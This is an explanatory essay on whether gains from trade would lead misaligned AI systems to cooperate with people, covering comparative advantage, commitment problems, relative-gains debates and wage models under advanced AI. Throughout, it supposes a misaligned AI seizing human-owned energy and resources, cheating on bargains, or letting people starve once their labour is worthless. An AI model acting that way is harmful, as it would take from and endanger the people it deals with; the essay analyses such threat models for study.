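# Do gains from trade give AI agents a reason to cooperate?

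## The argument and what comparative advantage proves

Gains from trade are how much more two agents get in total when they trade than when each works alone. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, including people, companies, states and AI systems. Economists have used the idea since the eighteenth century to explain why people specialise in one job and why countries import goods they could make at home.

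More recently, writers on AI have applied the idea to misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals people don't want. AI companies are trying to build systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision, and nobody yet knows how to make sure those goals are the ones people want. Energy, money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable misaligned system would probably try to acquire them, and people currently own most of these resources. A common fear is that the system would seize them. According to the gains-from-trade argument, buying can use fewer resources than seizing, and a system with no regard for people could still prefer to trade with them. The reasoning doesn't require either side to be human, so it applies equally to two AI systems that want different things.

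Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. There are gains from trade between the two agents.
2. Those gains exceed the cost of keeping the partner going and of dealing with it.
3. Each side gets more from trade than from predation, which means taking another agent's output or resources without payment.
4. Both sides will keep the bargain once they have made it.
5. They can agree on terms, including how to divide the gain.

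If all five premises hold for both sides, each has a self-interested reason to cooperate, whatever its goals are. If any one fails, the conclusion does not follow. For example, two agents that could both gain a great deal from a deal will not make it if neither trusts the other to honour it. Yet much of the public argument has been about the theory of comparative advantage, which supports the first premise and has very little bearing on the other four.

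### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the fullest legal case. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that AI systems able to plan and act on their own should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. In their game-theoretic model, the gains from many small contracts eventually outweigh anything either side could win by attacking. This result depends on AI systems having these rights. Under present law they can neither own anything nor enforce a promise, and Salib and Goldstein expect this to lead to a conflict between humans and AI systems that leaves both worse off.

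The economist Henry Thompson reaches a fairly hopeful conclusion by a different argument. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a system far stronger than any human government and finds that it often has reason to leave people productive. This supports cooperation less than it may seem to, because in two of the four scenarios the system takes a share of what people make without ever paying for it, and leaves them just enough to keep producing. But Thompson does use comparative advantage to explain why such a system would have any use for human output. Even if it could produce zinc better than people can, its processing power might be worth more when used for interstellar engineering.

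Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argues that a contract does not require shared values, a point that underlies both of these positions. An AI system may do what its employer wants because it cares about the same things or because it is earning a wage. A system that wanted only paperclips could take a job, do it properly and spend its wages on paperclips. Giving a machine a faithful copy of human values looks very hard, since small errors could matter a great deal once a highly skilled machine acts on them. Employing a machine with different values requires a setting in which honest work pays, and people have some experience of building such settings.

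Other writers think the economics does not support so strong a conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI safety, attacks the idea that humanity could pay superintelligent systems to leave the Earth its sunlight. He works through the theorem with two imaginary countries that make hotdogs and buns, and gets the textbook result: one country saves an hour of labour by trading and the other saves five. He accepts this result but objects to what people infer from it. A forum post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, similarly accepts that a powerful AI would rather trade with people than ignore them, but denies that this makes anyone safer. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, discusses an online tool that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built to illustrate the theory, and asks how people who own no capital would live if AI outcompeted their labour.

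Both camps accept the theorem but disagree about how much follows from it.

### Hamburgers and cat videos

The theorem rests on opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by using a resource for one thing instead of its best alternative. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour for the same return and charges $300. Alice is faster, but the half hour would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

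Alice has an absolute advantage in tax returns because she can produce one with fewer resources (here, less time) than Betty. Betty has the comparative advantage because she can produce one at a lower opportunity cost. By this definition, an agent can be worse than another at everything and still have a comparative advantage in something.

The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies this to a human and a machine with a very large gap in ability. Each can make hamburgers and cat videos, and the only input is energy, measured in joules.

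| | Energy for one hamburger | Energy for one video | Hamburgers given up to make one video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods: it is 2,000 times as efficient as the human at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos. But the AI uses 20 joules to make a video, enough to make four hamburgers, whereas the human gives up only one hamburger to make a video. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in videos, and the AI has it in hamburgers.

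Now suppose the human makes one more video, giving up one hamburger to do so, and the AI makes one fewer. The AI uses the 20 joules it saves to make four more hamburgers. Neither has used more energy, and together they have the same number of videos as before and three more hamburgers, which are the gain from trade.

The price determines how the gains from trade are divided. The human will not sell a video for less than one hamburger, because making a hamburger takes the human the same energy as making a video. The AI will not give more than four hamburgers, because making four takes it as much energy as making the video itself. Both sides prefer any price between one and four to no deal. Economists call the set of such deals the bargaining range. The post uses a price of two, so the human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead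 of 20. Other prices work out as follows.

| Price of a video | Human saves | AI saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hamburger | nothing | 15 joules (3 hamburgers) |
| 2 hamburgers | 10,000 joules (1 hamburger) | 10 joules (2 hamburgers) |
| 3 hamburgers | 20,000 joules (2 hamburgers) | 5 joules (1 hamburger) |
| 4 hamburgers | 30,000 joules (3 hamburgers) | nothing |

The savings add up to three hamburgers at any price. A situation is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. Haggling over the price is zero-sum because if the price rises from two hamburgers to three, the human gains one hamburger and the AI loses one. The decision whether to trade at all is not zero-sum, because both sides do better at a price of two than with no trade.

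The same reasoning works for any two agents and any two goods that both of them want, however large the gap in ability, provided that their opportunity costs differ. The gain disappears if one agent is more efficient by the same proportion at producing both goods. If the AI needed 20 joules for a hamburger as well as for a video, it would be 500 times as efficient as the human at each. Both would then give up one hamburger to make a video, so no price would let both benefit from trade.

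David Ricardo published the classic version of the argument in 1817, in the chapter *On Foreign Trade* of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (the passage is reprinted by the Future of Freedom Foundation). In his example, Portugal needs the labour of 80 men to make a given quantity of wine and 90 to make a given quantity of cloth, while England needs 120 for the same wine and 100 for the same cloth. Ricardo concludes that Portugal will still import English cloth, because it can get more cloth by putting its capital into wine and trading the wine than by making the cloth itself. John Stuart Mill's essay *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations* credits Ricardo with the first accurate account of the benefit of foreign trade. Earlier writers saw such trade mainly as an outlet for surplus produce. After Ricardo, economists measured its benefit by what the imports would have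 cost to make at home.

The theorem guarantees a gain but sets no minimum size for it. At a price of two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules on each video. If it has to use 10 joules to find the human, check the work and arrange delivery, it gains nothing from the trade. The first premise would then still be true, but the second would be false.

### Gains that need no comparative advantage

Trade can also benefit both sides when nobody produces anything, because two people may value the same object differently. Salib and Goldstein describe a schematic sale in which a seller holds goods worth 1 to her and a buyer values them at 6. At a price of 3, each gets a payoff of 3. Without the sale, each would have had 1, so their combined payoff rises from 2 to 6.

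Between humans and AI systems, gains of this kind might come from raw materials, land or electricity that one side can put to better use. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these gains are limited, because once each thing has reached whoever values it most, no further swaps of existing things are worth making. But people and machines can do new work every day, so exchanges of labour can go on indefinitely. This is why Salib and Goldstein put so much effort into arguing that human labour could stay valuable.

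A further gain comes from specialisation itself. Adam Smith gave the classic account in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describing a pin workshop in which ten men, each doing one or two of the steps, together made about 48,000 pins a day. He thought a single untrained man working alone could hardly have made twenty. Smith argued that a worker who repeats one operation becomes quicker at it, loses no time moving between tasks, and is more likely to find or use a machine suited to the job. These gains don't require the workers to differ at the start. Smith believed that people's natural talents differ less than their adult occupations suggest, and that much of the difference results from specialising.

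This matters for AI because a developer can run many copies of the same system. Identical copies have identical opportunity costs, so neither of two copies has a comparative advantage over the other, and Ricardo's theorem gives them no reason to trade. They may still divide their work. Suppose that two copies each need ten translations and ten computer programs, that every item takes 10 units of computing, and that a copy must first use 100 units to prepare for each kind of work, perhaps by reading the relevant documents. A copy that does everything for itself uses 200 units on preparation and 200 on the work, or 400 in total. If one copy, no matter which, makes all twenty translations, the other writes all twenty programs, and they swap ten for ten, each prepares only once and uses 300 units.

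Some of Smith's reasons may apply less to software than to pin-makers. If a copy gets better at translation through practice and its operator can transfer the improvement to the other copy as a file, the advantage of practice is temporary. Specialisation can continue to reduce preparation for longer, as long as each copy has to load its materials afresh. Copies that share a goal would divide the work without bargaining, as the departments of one firm do. Specialisation gives them a reason to trade, rather than just divide the work, only if each has goals of its own.

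### What the theorem assumes

Comparative advantage compares trading with working alone, so each price limit in the arithmetic above comes from what an agent could make for itself. Economists use the term "outside option" for what an agent would get without the deal in question. In Ricardo's theorem the outside option is always working alone, but in the real world it may be a deal with somebody else or the use of force.

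The milder complication is a rival supplier. If another human offers cat videos for 1.5 hamburgers, the AI has no reason to give two, and the first human's bargaining range shrinks from 1–4 hamburgers to 1–1.5. Yudkowsky makes this point with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The sunlight that falls on the Earth is about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion fortune. For someone to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77, he must value it at $77 and be unable to find one for less elsewhere.

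Force is the more serious problem. The theorem assumes that each party's holdings are secure, and that each can and will leave the other alone if they make no deal. It shows that the AI does better by trading with the human than by ignoring the human, but not whether it would do better still by taking the human's energy supply. In the example it well might, because the human uses 10,000 joules to make the video that saves the AI 10 joules, and the AI could make 500 videos with that much energy. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that trade adds no security of its own. If people already have guarantees against seizure, comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with them, but it doesn't supply those guarantees. One commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that a superintelligence that can force people to do things has no need to trade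 with them.

That criticism of the theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that force would be worthwhile, because the example omits the losses and risks of fighting as well as the option to fight. Comparing trade with force requires figures for both, and Ricardo's theorem has none for force.

The theorem also assumes that traders keep their deals. Suppose the human and the AI agree to swap one video for two hamburgers. Each must send its part before seeing what the other has sent, they will never meet again, and no court will enforce the deal. The table shows the result for each side, measured in the number of hamburgers it could have made with its own energy.

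| | AI sends two hamburgers | AI sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human sends a video | Human gains 1, AI gains 2 | Human loses 1, AI gains 4 |
| Human sends nothing | Human gains 2, AI loses 2 | Neither gains or loses |

The human does better by sending nothing, whatever the AI does. If the AI sends the hamburgers, the human gets 2 rather than 1, and if it does not, the human gets 0 rather than losing 1. The AI also does better by sending nothing, since it gets 4 rather than 2 if the human sends their goods and avoids a loss of 2 if the human does not. So neither sends anything, although both would have preferred the honest swap.

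Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The outcome in which neither sends anything is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The honest swap is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain by cheating. Comparative advantage still makes three extra hamburgers possible, but that gain does not by itself give either side a reason to keep its promise. This is why Salib and Goldstein emphasize contract law, which changes the payoffs by making a side that cheats pay damages.

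Finally, the theorem assumes that the number of agents and their abilities are fixed. Neither assumption is safe for AI. If the AI in the example learned to make a video for 10 joules instead of 20, making one would mean giving up two hamburgers, and the gain from trade would fall from three hamburgers to one. At 5 joules the gain would vanish. But if the AI instead learned to make a hamburger for 2.5 joules, making a video would mean giving up eight hamburgers, and the gain would rise to seven. Progress in AI can therefore increase the gains from trade or eliminate them, depending on which tasks the AI gets better at fastest.

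A different difficulty is that AI systems can be copied. Alice hires an accountant because her time is limited. An AI system can run as many copies as its hardware and electricity allow, so time is not its scarce resource, as Salib and Goldstein recognise. Their case for lasting human comparative advantage therefore depends on some other scarce resource, such as computer chips, which people do not use up by staying alive. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* describes the unfavourable case, in which the inputs that sustain a worker could instead produce more AI labour. Humans would then have a comparative advantage "only in theory".

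Even where every assumption holds, the theorem does not settle how the gains divide, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out. Nor does it settle whether a partner earns enough to live on. Suppose the human in the example has 100,000 joules a day, enough to make either ten hamburgers or ten videos to trade. The videos bring in twenty hamburgers at a price of two each, but barely more than ten at a price just above one. Both prices leave both sides better off than working alone, yet a person who needs fifteen hamburgers a day to survive would starve at the lower one. A person who needs fifty would starve at every price the AI would accept, because ten videos can never fetch more than forty. Yudkowsky says that the arithmetic depends on assuming that everyone's labour goes on existing, and his example is the horse after the arrival of the car. Horses may still have had a comparative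 advantage in some kind of haulage, but the work did not always cover the cost of their hay.

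## Goals that leave nothing to trade

The first premise, that trade offers gains, looks weakest when two agents want very different things. Whether such agents have anything to exchange depends on how their goals are related.

Two agents may have different goals that don't conflict. For example, one wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and there is plenty of steel for both. If steel runs short, the agents compete for it, because steel made into staples can't be used for paperclips. Goals can also be directly opposed, as when one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as few as possible.

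Only direct opposition makes the whole relationship zero-sum. If one agent wants more paperclips and the other wants fewer, any change in the number that suits one is bad for the other, so no deal can suit both. Two chess programs are in the same position during a game. The opposed agents don't even share an interest in avoiding the waste of a fight. If fighting burns energy that would have gone into paperclips, the agent that wants fewer paperclips gains from the waste.

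Agents that compete for resources are much better placed to trade. Suppose the paperclip maker and the staple maker share a power supply of 100 units a day and take 50 each. Dividing those 100 units is zero-sum. But suppose one of them owns sunny land, the other can build solar panels, and together they could add 40 units a day after costs. If they split the new power evenly, each has 70 units and can make more of what it wants. They may still disagree about how to divide the 140 units, but both would rather divide 140 than 100. A misaligned AI system that wants energy for its own project competes with people in this way, so both sides can still gain from trade.

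Matter and energy are finite, so production can't grow forever. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik considers factions dividing everything that civilisation could ever reach. He argues that they can still gain from trade if they need different resources. A faction that wants to run simulated minds needs stars for energy, while one that wants paperclips needs planets for iron and carbon, so they can swap planets for stars. That gain disappears if both want every resource in the same proportions. Tomasik notes that a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser that care only about how much they get on average would then be indifferent between a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third and a gamble that gives one a two-thirds chance of getting everything and the other a one-third chance.

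But that comparison leaves out the cost of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, even though the sum is fixed.

Opposition also has to be complete to rule out a deal. Take two agents that disagree about both a dam and a school.

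| | Dam only | School only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to first agent | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Value to second agent | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Suppose one agent values a dam at +3 and a school at −1, while a second agent dislikes the dam but likes the school even more strongly. Each would block the other's project if it came up alone, but both prefer building the two together to building neither. Tomasik represents values as arrows in a space with one dimension for each thing an agent might care about, and two agents are in total conflict only if their arrows point in exactly opposite directions. That would be the case if the second agent valued the dam at −3 and the school at +1, because it would then lose exactly what the first agent gained from any combination of the projects.

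### Caring about who gains more

An agent might also turn down a profitable deal because its partner would profit more. A simple formula captures this concern for relative position:

value of a deal = own gain − k × the other side's gain

Here k measures how much the agent minds the other's gain, and k = 0 means it doesn't mind at all. Suppose both sides have the same k and a deal gives them gains of a and b. The deal suits both only if a is greater than kb and b is greater than ka. Adding these conditions gives a + b > k(a + b), so if the total gain is positive, k must be below 1.

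A higher k also narrows the range of acceptable splits. If the total gain is 10, an agent's share s must be greater than k(10 − s), or equivalently, greater than 10k/(1 + k).

| k | Each side's share of a gain of 10 must lie between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 and 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 and 5.26 |
| 1 or more | no share suits both |

At k = 1.2, even an equal split is worth −1 to each side (5 minus 6), and each would welcome an accident that made both of them lose 5. If the two sides have different values of k, a deal is possible when the product of those values is less than 1. So a fairly envious party can still trade with one that has little envy, if the envious party gets the larger share.

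In the earlier example of hamburgers and cat videos, if both sides had a k of 0.5 and measured their gains in hamburgers, the bargaining range for a video would shrink from 1–4 hamburgers to 2–3. At a price of two, the AI saves more hamburgers than the human does, but only a thousandth as many joules, so an AI with the same k that compared joules would refuse. The formula therefore needs a common measure of gain, and the choice of measure can decide whether a deal goes through.

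Political scientists have argued about relative gains for decades. Realists think states are wary of partners that gain more because no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements. Joseph Grieco defended this view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) against institutionalists, who thought international institutions could help states cooperate despite this anarchy. He argued that a state will refuse even large gains if it expects its partner to gain more, because its security depends on its strength relative to other states.

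Grieco's formula differs from the one above because it subtracts k times the gap between the two gains, rather than k times the other side's whole gain. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tests it on a state that expects to gain 25 while its partner gains 60. With k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state should accept, although under Grieco's verbal rule it should refuse. The formula favours cooperation even more than this example suggests, because a k of 1 has the same effect as 0.5 in the simpler formula, and no value of k, however high, rules out an even split. Concern for relative gains therefore blocks only lopsided deals, and the bigger winner can often fix these by giving back some of its gain.

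Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state that hates to see an ally gain more from an alliance may still join it if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the dispute between realists and institutionalists to the constraints that states face, whereas researchers had generally traced it to different assumptions about what states want. Similarly, an AI agent without envy could still refuse a deal if its partner might later use the extra resources against it. A designer could not remove that kind of concern by changing the agent's goals, and would instead have to protect the agent against attack.

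Duncan Snidal answered the realists by arguing that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose each agent compares itself with the average of all the others. With two parties and k = 1, no deal is possible. With eleven parties, a partner is only one of ten others, so its gain raises their average by a tenth as much. The effective k falls to 0.1, and any share of the 10 between 0.91 and 9.09 suits both traders. An agent that refuses to trade also falls behind those that trade.

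In a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument rather than confronting it. Snidal replied with another proof, meant to show that his result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco criticized. Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the analysis still rested on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions.

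The averaging example is weak in that it treats every other party as equally important. An agent with one dangerous rival and a hundred harmless neighbours is close to the two-party case. If k = 1 and the agent and its rival each direct nine-tenths of their concern at the other, each side's share in a deal between them must again lie between 4.74 and 5.26. Adding parties helps most when no single party is a serious threat.

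*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), by the political scientist Steven Miller, argues that the contrast between absolute and relative gains is confusing. Miller discusses the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed their existing border, which China had largely imposed. He argues that India lost, measured against all the land it wanted, and that the goodwill that followed was a separate benefit. Both countries could therefore gain from a better relationship even though dividing the land was zero-sum.

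### Stakes that cannot be split

These examples all involve things that come in small units, such as dollars or joules, but some prizes seem indivisible. Only one party can have sole control of a territory or the final say over an institution, and if each would rather fight than let the other have it, a deal may seem impossible.

Fearon accepts that a prize that can't be divided could in principle explain a war, but doubts that it often does. One side can take the prize and compensate the other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The parties can link the dispute to another issue and settle both. They can take turns, or they can draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts without a war between families.

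States often fail to use such devices. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and probably nobody considered letting the two candidates reign in alternate years. Fearon attributes this to convention and domestic politics, since a throne could in principle change hands on a schedule. Other scholars think indivisibility matters more than he allows. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes Hassner's work on sacred places, which people often regard as inherently indivisible. He also describes Goddard's argument that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it.

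Tomasik cites evidence that offering people money to compromise on a sacred value makes them less willing to do it. They are more willing if the other side gives up something sacred too.

Powell argues that two sides could still agree over a prize that nobody can divide, because fighting is a kind of lottery with added costs. Suppose the $100 in Fearon's example were a single object that neither side could share or sell. Fighting would still be worth $30 to each side, while tossing a coin for the object would be worth $50, so both would prefer the coin toss.

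The loser of the coin toss would still fight, because it gets nothing by accepting the result and can expect $30 from a fight. The winner then also expects only $30. If both sides foresee this, the coin toss is worth no more to them than fighting straight away. Powell compares this to arbitration between two companies, which saves them legal costs only if the loser can't refuse the ruling and go to court anyway.

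Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. If Powell is right, indivisible prizes do not threaten the first premise, because the gains still exist. They cast doubt on the fourth premise, that both sides will keep the bargain. Side payments, where they are possible, ease the problem somewhat. Unlike the loser of a coin toss, a party that gives up the prize in return for regular payments has a continuing reason to keep the peace.

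### Giving way on what matters least

Differences between goals can also increase the gains from a deal. Tomasik's main example is a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of taking full control of the future. If winning is worth 100 to a side and losing is worth 0, the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

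The ecologists care more about the diversity of species and about large animals than about the number of insects, which leaves room for a compromise even though the two positions sound opposed. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this arrangement at about 60, and each would be certain to get it.

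He also gives a formula for such a trade-off, in which the ecologists' result is 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists' result is w. The first 10 points for the welfarists lower the ecologists' result by only 1 point, while the last 10 lower it by 19. Both sides gain by making the concessions that lose them little and leaving out the ones that lose them a lot. If both had cared mainly about elephants, with one side wanting them kept and the other wanting them gone, neither could have helped the other much at little loss to itself.

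Toby Ord describes a smaller deal of this kind in *Moral Trade*. Victoria cares most about animals, and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would do this for the other's cause alone, but through the trade each makes a modest sacrifice and gets more of what they value most.

Favours can require even less sacrifice than this. Tomasik imagines a staple maximiser making some paperclips too, by using a staple design with room for a paperclip inside. Some goals also take few resources to satisfy in full. People who want humanity to survive on Earth need only a tiny part of the resources in space, so they would gain greatly by swapping a small chance of controlling everything for a guarantee of that part. But the other side needs a reason to agree, and in Tomasik's account each faction's bargaining power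 comes mainly from its chance of winning. A faction that is almost certain to lose has little to offer in return.

In 2008 Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of issues such as gun control take the part of their spending that cancels out and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this, although such compromises ought to be common if they are so attractive. He suggests as possible reasons that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and that the spending may not cancel neatly. For example, Planned Parenthood provides many services besides lobbying on abortion. He also points to the many compromises people make in legislatures and in business.

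A few agents would turn down even a generous compromise. For example, an agent might value resources by the square of the amount it holds. Half of 10 units is then worth 25 to it, while an even chance of getting all 10 is worth 50 on average, so it would rather gamble than split them. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Two such agents could still gain by drawing lots instead of fighting, but only if the loser accepted the result.

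## When a partner's work is worth less than its upkeep

Under the second premise, the gains from trade have to cover the cost of dealing with the partner. They also have to cover the partner's upkeep (the resources it needs to stay alive and able to work), unless the partner can cover it some other way.

The legal proposal of Salib and Goldstein depends on this premise. If human labour became worthless, contract rights for AI systems would stop making people safer once the two sides had no more resources to swap, and an AI system would again do best by seizing what people own. Salib and Goldstein therefore set out two conditions under which human work would stay worth buying, however capable AI became:

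1. What limits the AI is a resource that human labour uses little of.
2. The AI loses a lot by diverting a unit of that resource to another task.

In one thought experiment, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so its search never ends. It is also better than people at every job involved, including maintaining its own servers. If a shortage of computer chips limits its search, it gains by hiring people to maintain the servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. It could pay them in energy or with the formula for a vaccine. If a shortage of energy limits its search, it will do the maintenance itself, because it needs less energy for the job than a person does.

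### Paying for a day's work

Whether a person could live on what an AI would offer for their work depends on which resource the AI is short of. Suppose a person needs 100 units of energy a day to live, and the AI could do that person's daily work with 10. If the AI is short only of energy, it will offer at most 10 units, because it could do the work itself with that amount. The person would then get at most a tenth of the energy they need to live.

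Now suppose the job would also tie up a chip for an hour, and that the AI could otherwise use the chip for something worth 500 units of energy. If the AI does the job itself, it now gives up 510 units, so any wage between 100 and 510 supports the person and leaves the AI better off.

But the chip-hour is worth 500 units only while chips are hard to get. If the AI can make another for 50, it loses only 50 by diverting one. The most it will pay the person then falls to 60, which again isn't enough to live on.

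| The AI's situation | Most it will pay for a day's work | Left after the person's upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Short of energy only | 10 | −90 |
| Short of chips, and unable to make more | 510 | 410 |
| Able to make a chip-hour for 50 | 60 | −40 |

The theorem of comparative advantage holds in every row. A person who already had food and shelter, and nothing better to do, could sell a day's work for 9 units, and both sides would gain. Trade fails in the first and last rows only if the work has to cover the worker's upkeep.

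The last row also shows why it matters that AI systems can be copied. An AI that can make chips will keep adding copies until another chip-hour is worth no more than it costs to make.

Chips are scarce now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. That is far fewer than the number of human workers, although efficient open models could bring the total into the billions. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the AI's cost of doing the job in the second row fell that fast, it would drop from 510 units to about 39 within a year.

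### Smith's defence of human work

The recent debate about these conditions began in March 2024, when the economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. In his example, a certain amount of computing power creates $1,000 of value in an hour of doctor's work, while a human doctor creates $200. The same computing power could create $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would waste half its value, so the human should see the patient.

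Many readers replied that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that more AI would also make society richer, and a richer society would bid more for AI's best uses. The value given up by diverting AI to lesser tasks would then rise instead of falling to zero. The wage in the second row would hold if the value of a chip-hour rose as fast as the computing needed for the job fell. But Smith's answer gives no reason to expect that, and a wage well above zero can still be below upkeep.

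Smith saw energy as the weak point in his argument, because people and AI both need it. If AI's owners could easily turn energy into more computing, they might bid up energy prices until other people couldn't afford food. He compared this to the way agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He thought other bottlenecks would probably prevent this, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making factories expensive. If that changed, he expected governments to step in. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that readers could take it as a case for some legal limit on data centres.

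One reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that this last step replaces economics with politics. A government may well refuse to let people starve, but then that refusal protects them, not comparative advantage. The reply also points out that most jobs use up valuable inputs. If a human driver crashes more delivery vans than an AI would, the extra damage lowers the wage the employer can offer. It adds that the jobs that suit people may change faster than people can retrain, a problem Smith had also raised.

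In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Dillon adds that if extra AI workers are cheap enough and easy enough to add, the market wage for human labour should approach zero.

### What happened to horses

Dillon notes that the world has 40 percent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe 90 percent fewer. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's horses. Like Yudkowsky, Clark thought the horses' work no longer paid for their feed, let alone for breeding replacements.

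Smith explains the decline differently. Feed became cheaper over the period, but city land for stables and the labor of caring for horses became more expensive, and motor vehicles made better use of both. On either account, horses were replaced because their work was worth less than the resources they used.

The comparison with horses is weaker as a forecast of what would happen to people. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never chose to trade with their owners and couldn't leave. Ricardo's theorem didn't apply to them because they had no option of working alone.

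*AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that people can use new technology to become more productive and will control the wealth AI creates. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but they expect most people to become better off because they also have investment income. These replies work for people who have property and can keep it. Someone who owns nothing but the ability to work is much closer to the horse's position.

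### Models of wages under advanced AI

Two economic analyses from 2025 reach different conclusions about how far wages would fall. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computing can do every kind of work at some finite cost, and the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not expand. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality may be supplementary.

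In his model, machines end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though Ricardo's theorem seems to recommend that people and machines specialise. If people did all of one essential task and machines did the rest, the machines' output would grow every year while the people's did not, and the shortage of the human task would hold everything else back. At some point it would become worthwhile to put computing into that task as well. People could go on doing it, but they would no longer set its price.

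Their wage then follows a simple rule:

wage = computing needed to do the same work × value of a unit of computing

A person earns the value of the computing their work saves, much as the person in the table's second row could earn up to 510 for saving a chip-hour and a little energy. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, where employers bid wages up to that limit. A single powerful AI with no rival employers could offer less. Supplementary work that only people do also pays less than this limit, because otherwise someone would automate it.

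Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's total computing could eventually reach 10^54. Even at 10^18 each, ten billion people would supply about one part in 10^26 of that total.

Yet total wages in the model never fall below what they were before advanced AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a representative group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce as people did before. Their output there would be worth what they used to earn. In an efficient market such a move can't increase total output, so they must already be earning at least that much. Individual workers can still lose badly, especially if a software breakthrough suddenly automates the last task that only they could do.

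The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the AI-free zone also needs land and energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them, and wages can fall. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that the total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would not fall. Income from land could therefore make up for lower wages for people who own some, but people who own none could still end up worse off.

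Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the scarce input at the centre. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories, and W is land. A competitive employer pays a worker what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while technology and land stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c), where c reflects how much land matters to output. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter. If c is zero, wages don't change.

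Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he doubts it can do so forever. If productivity grew just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

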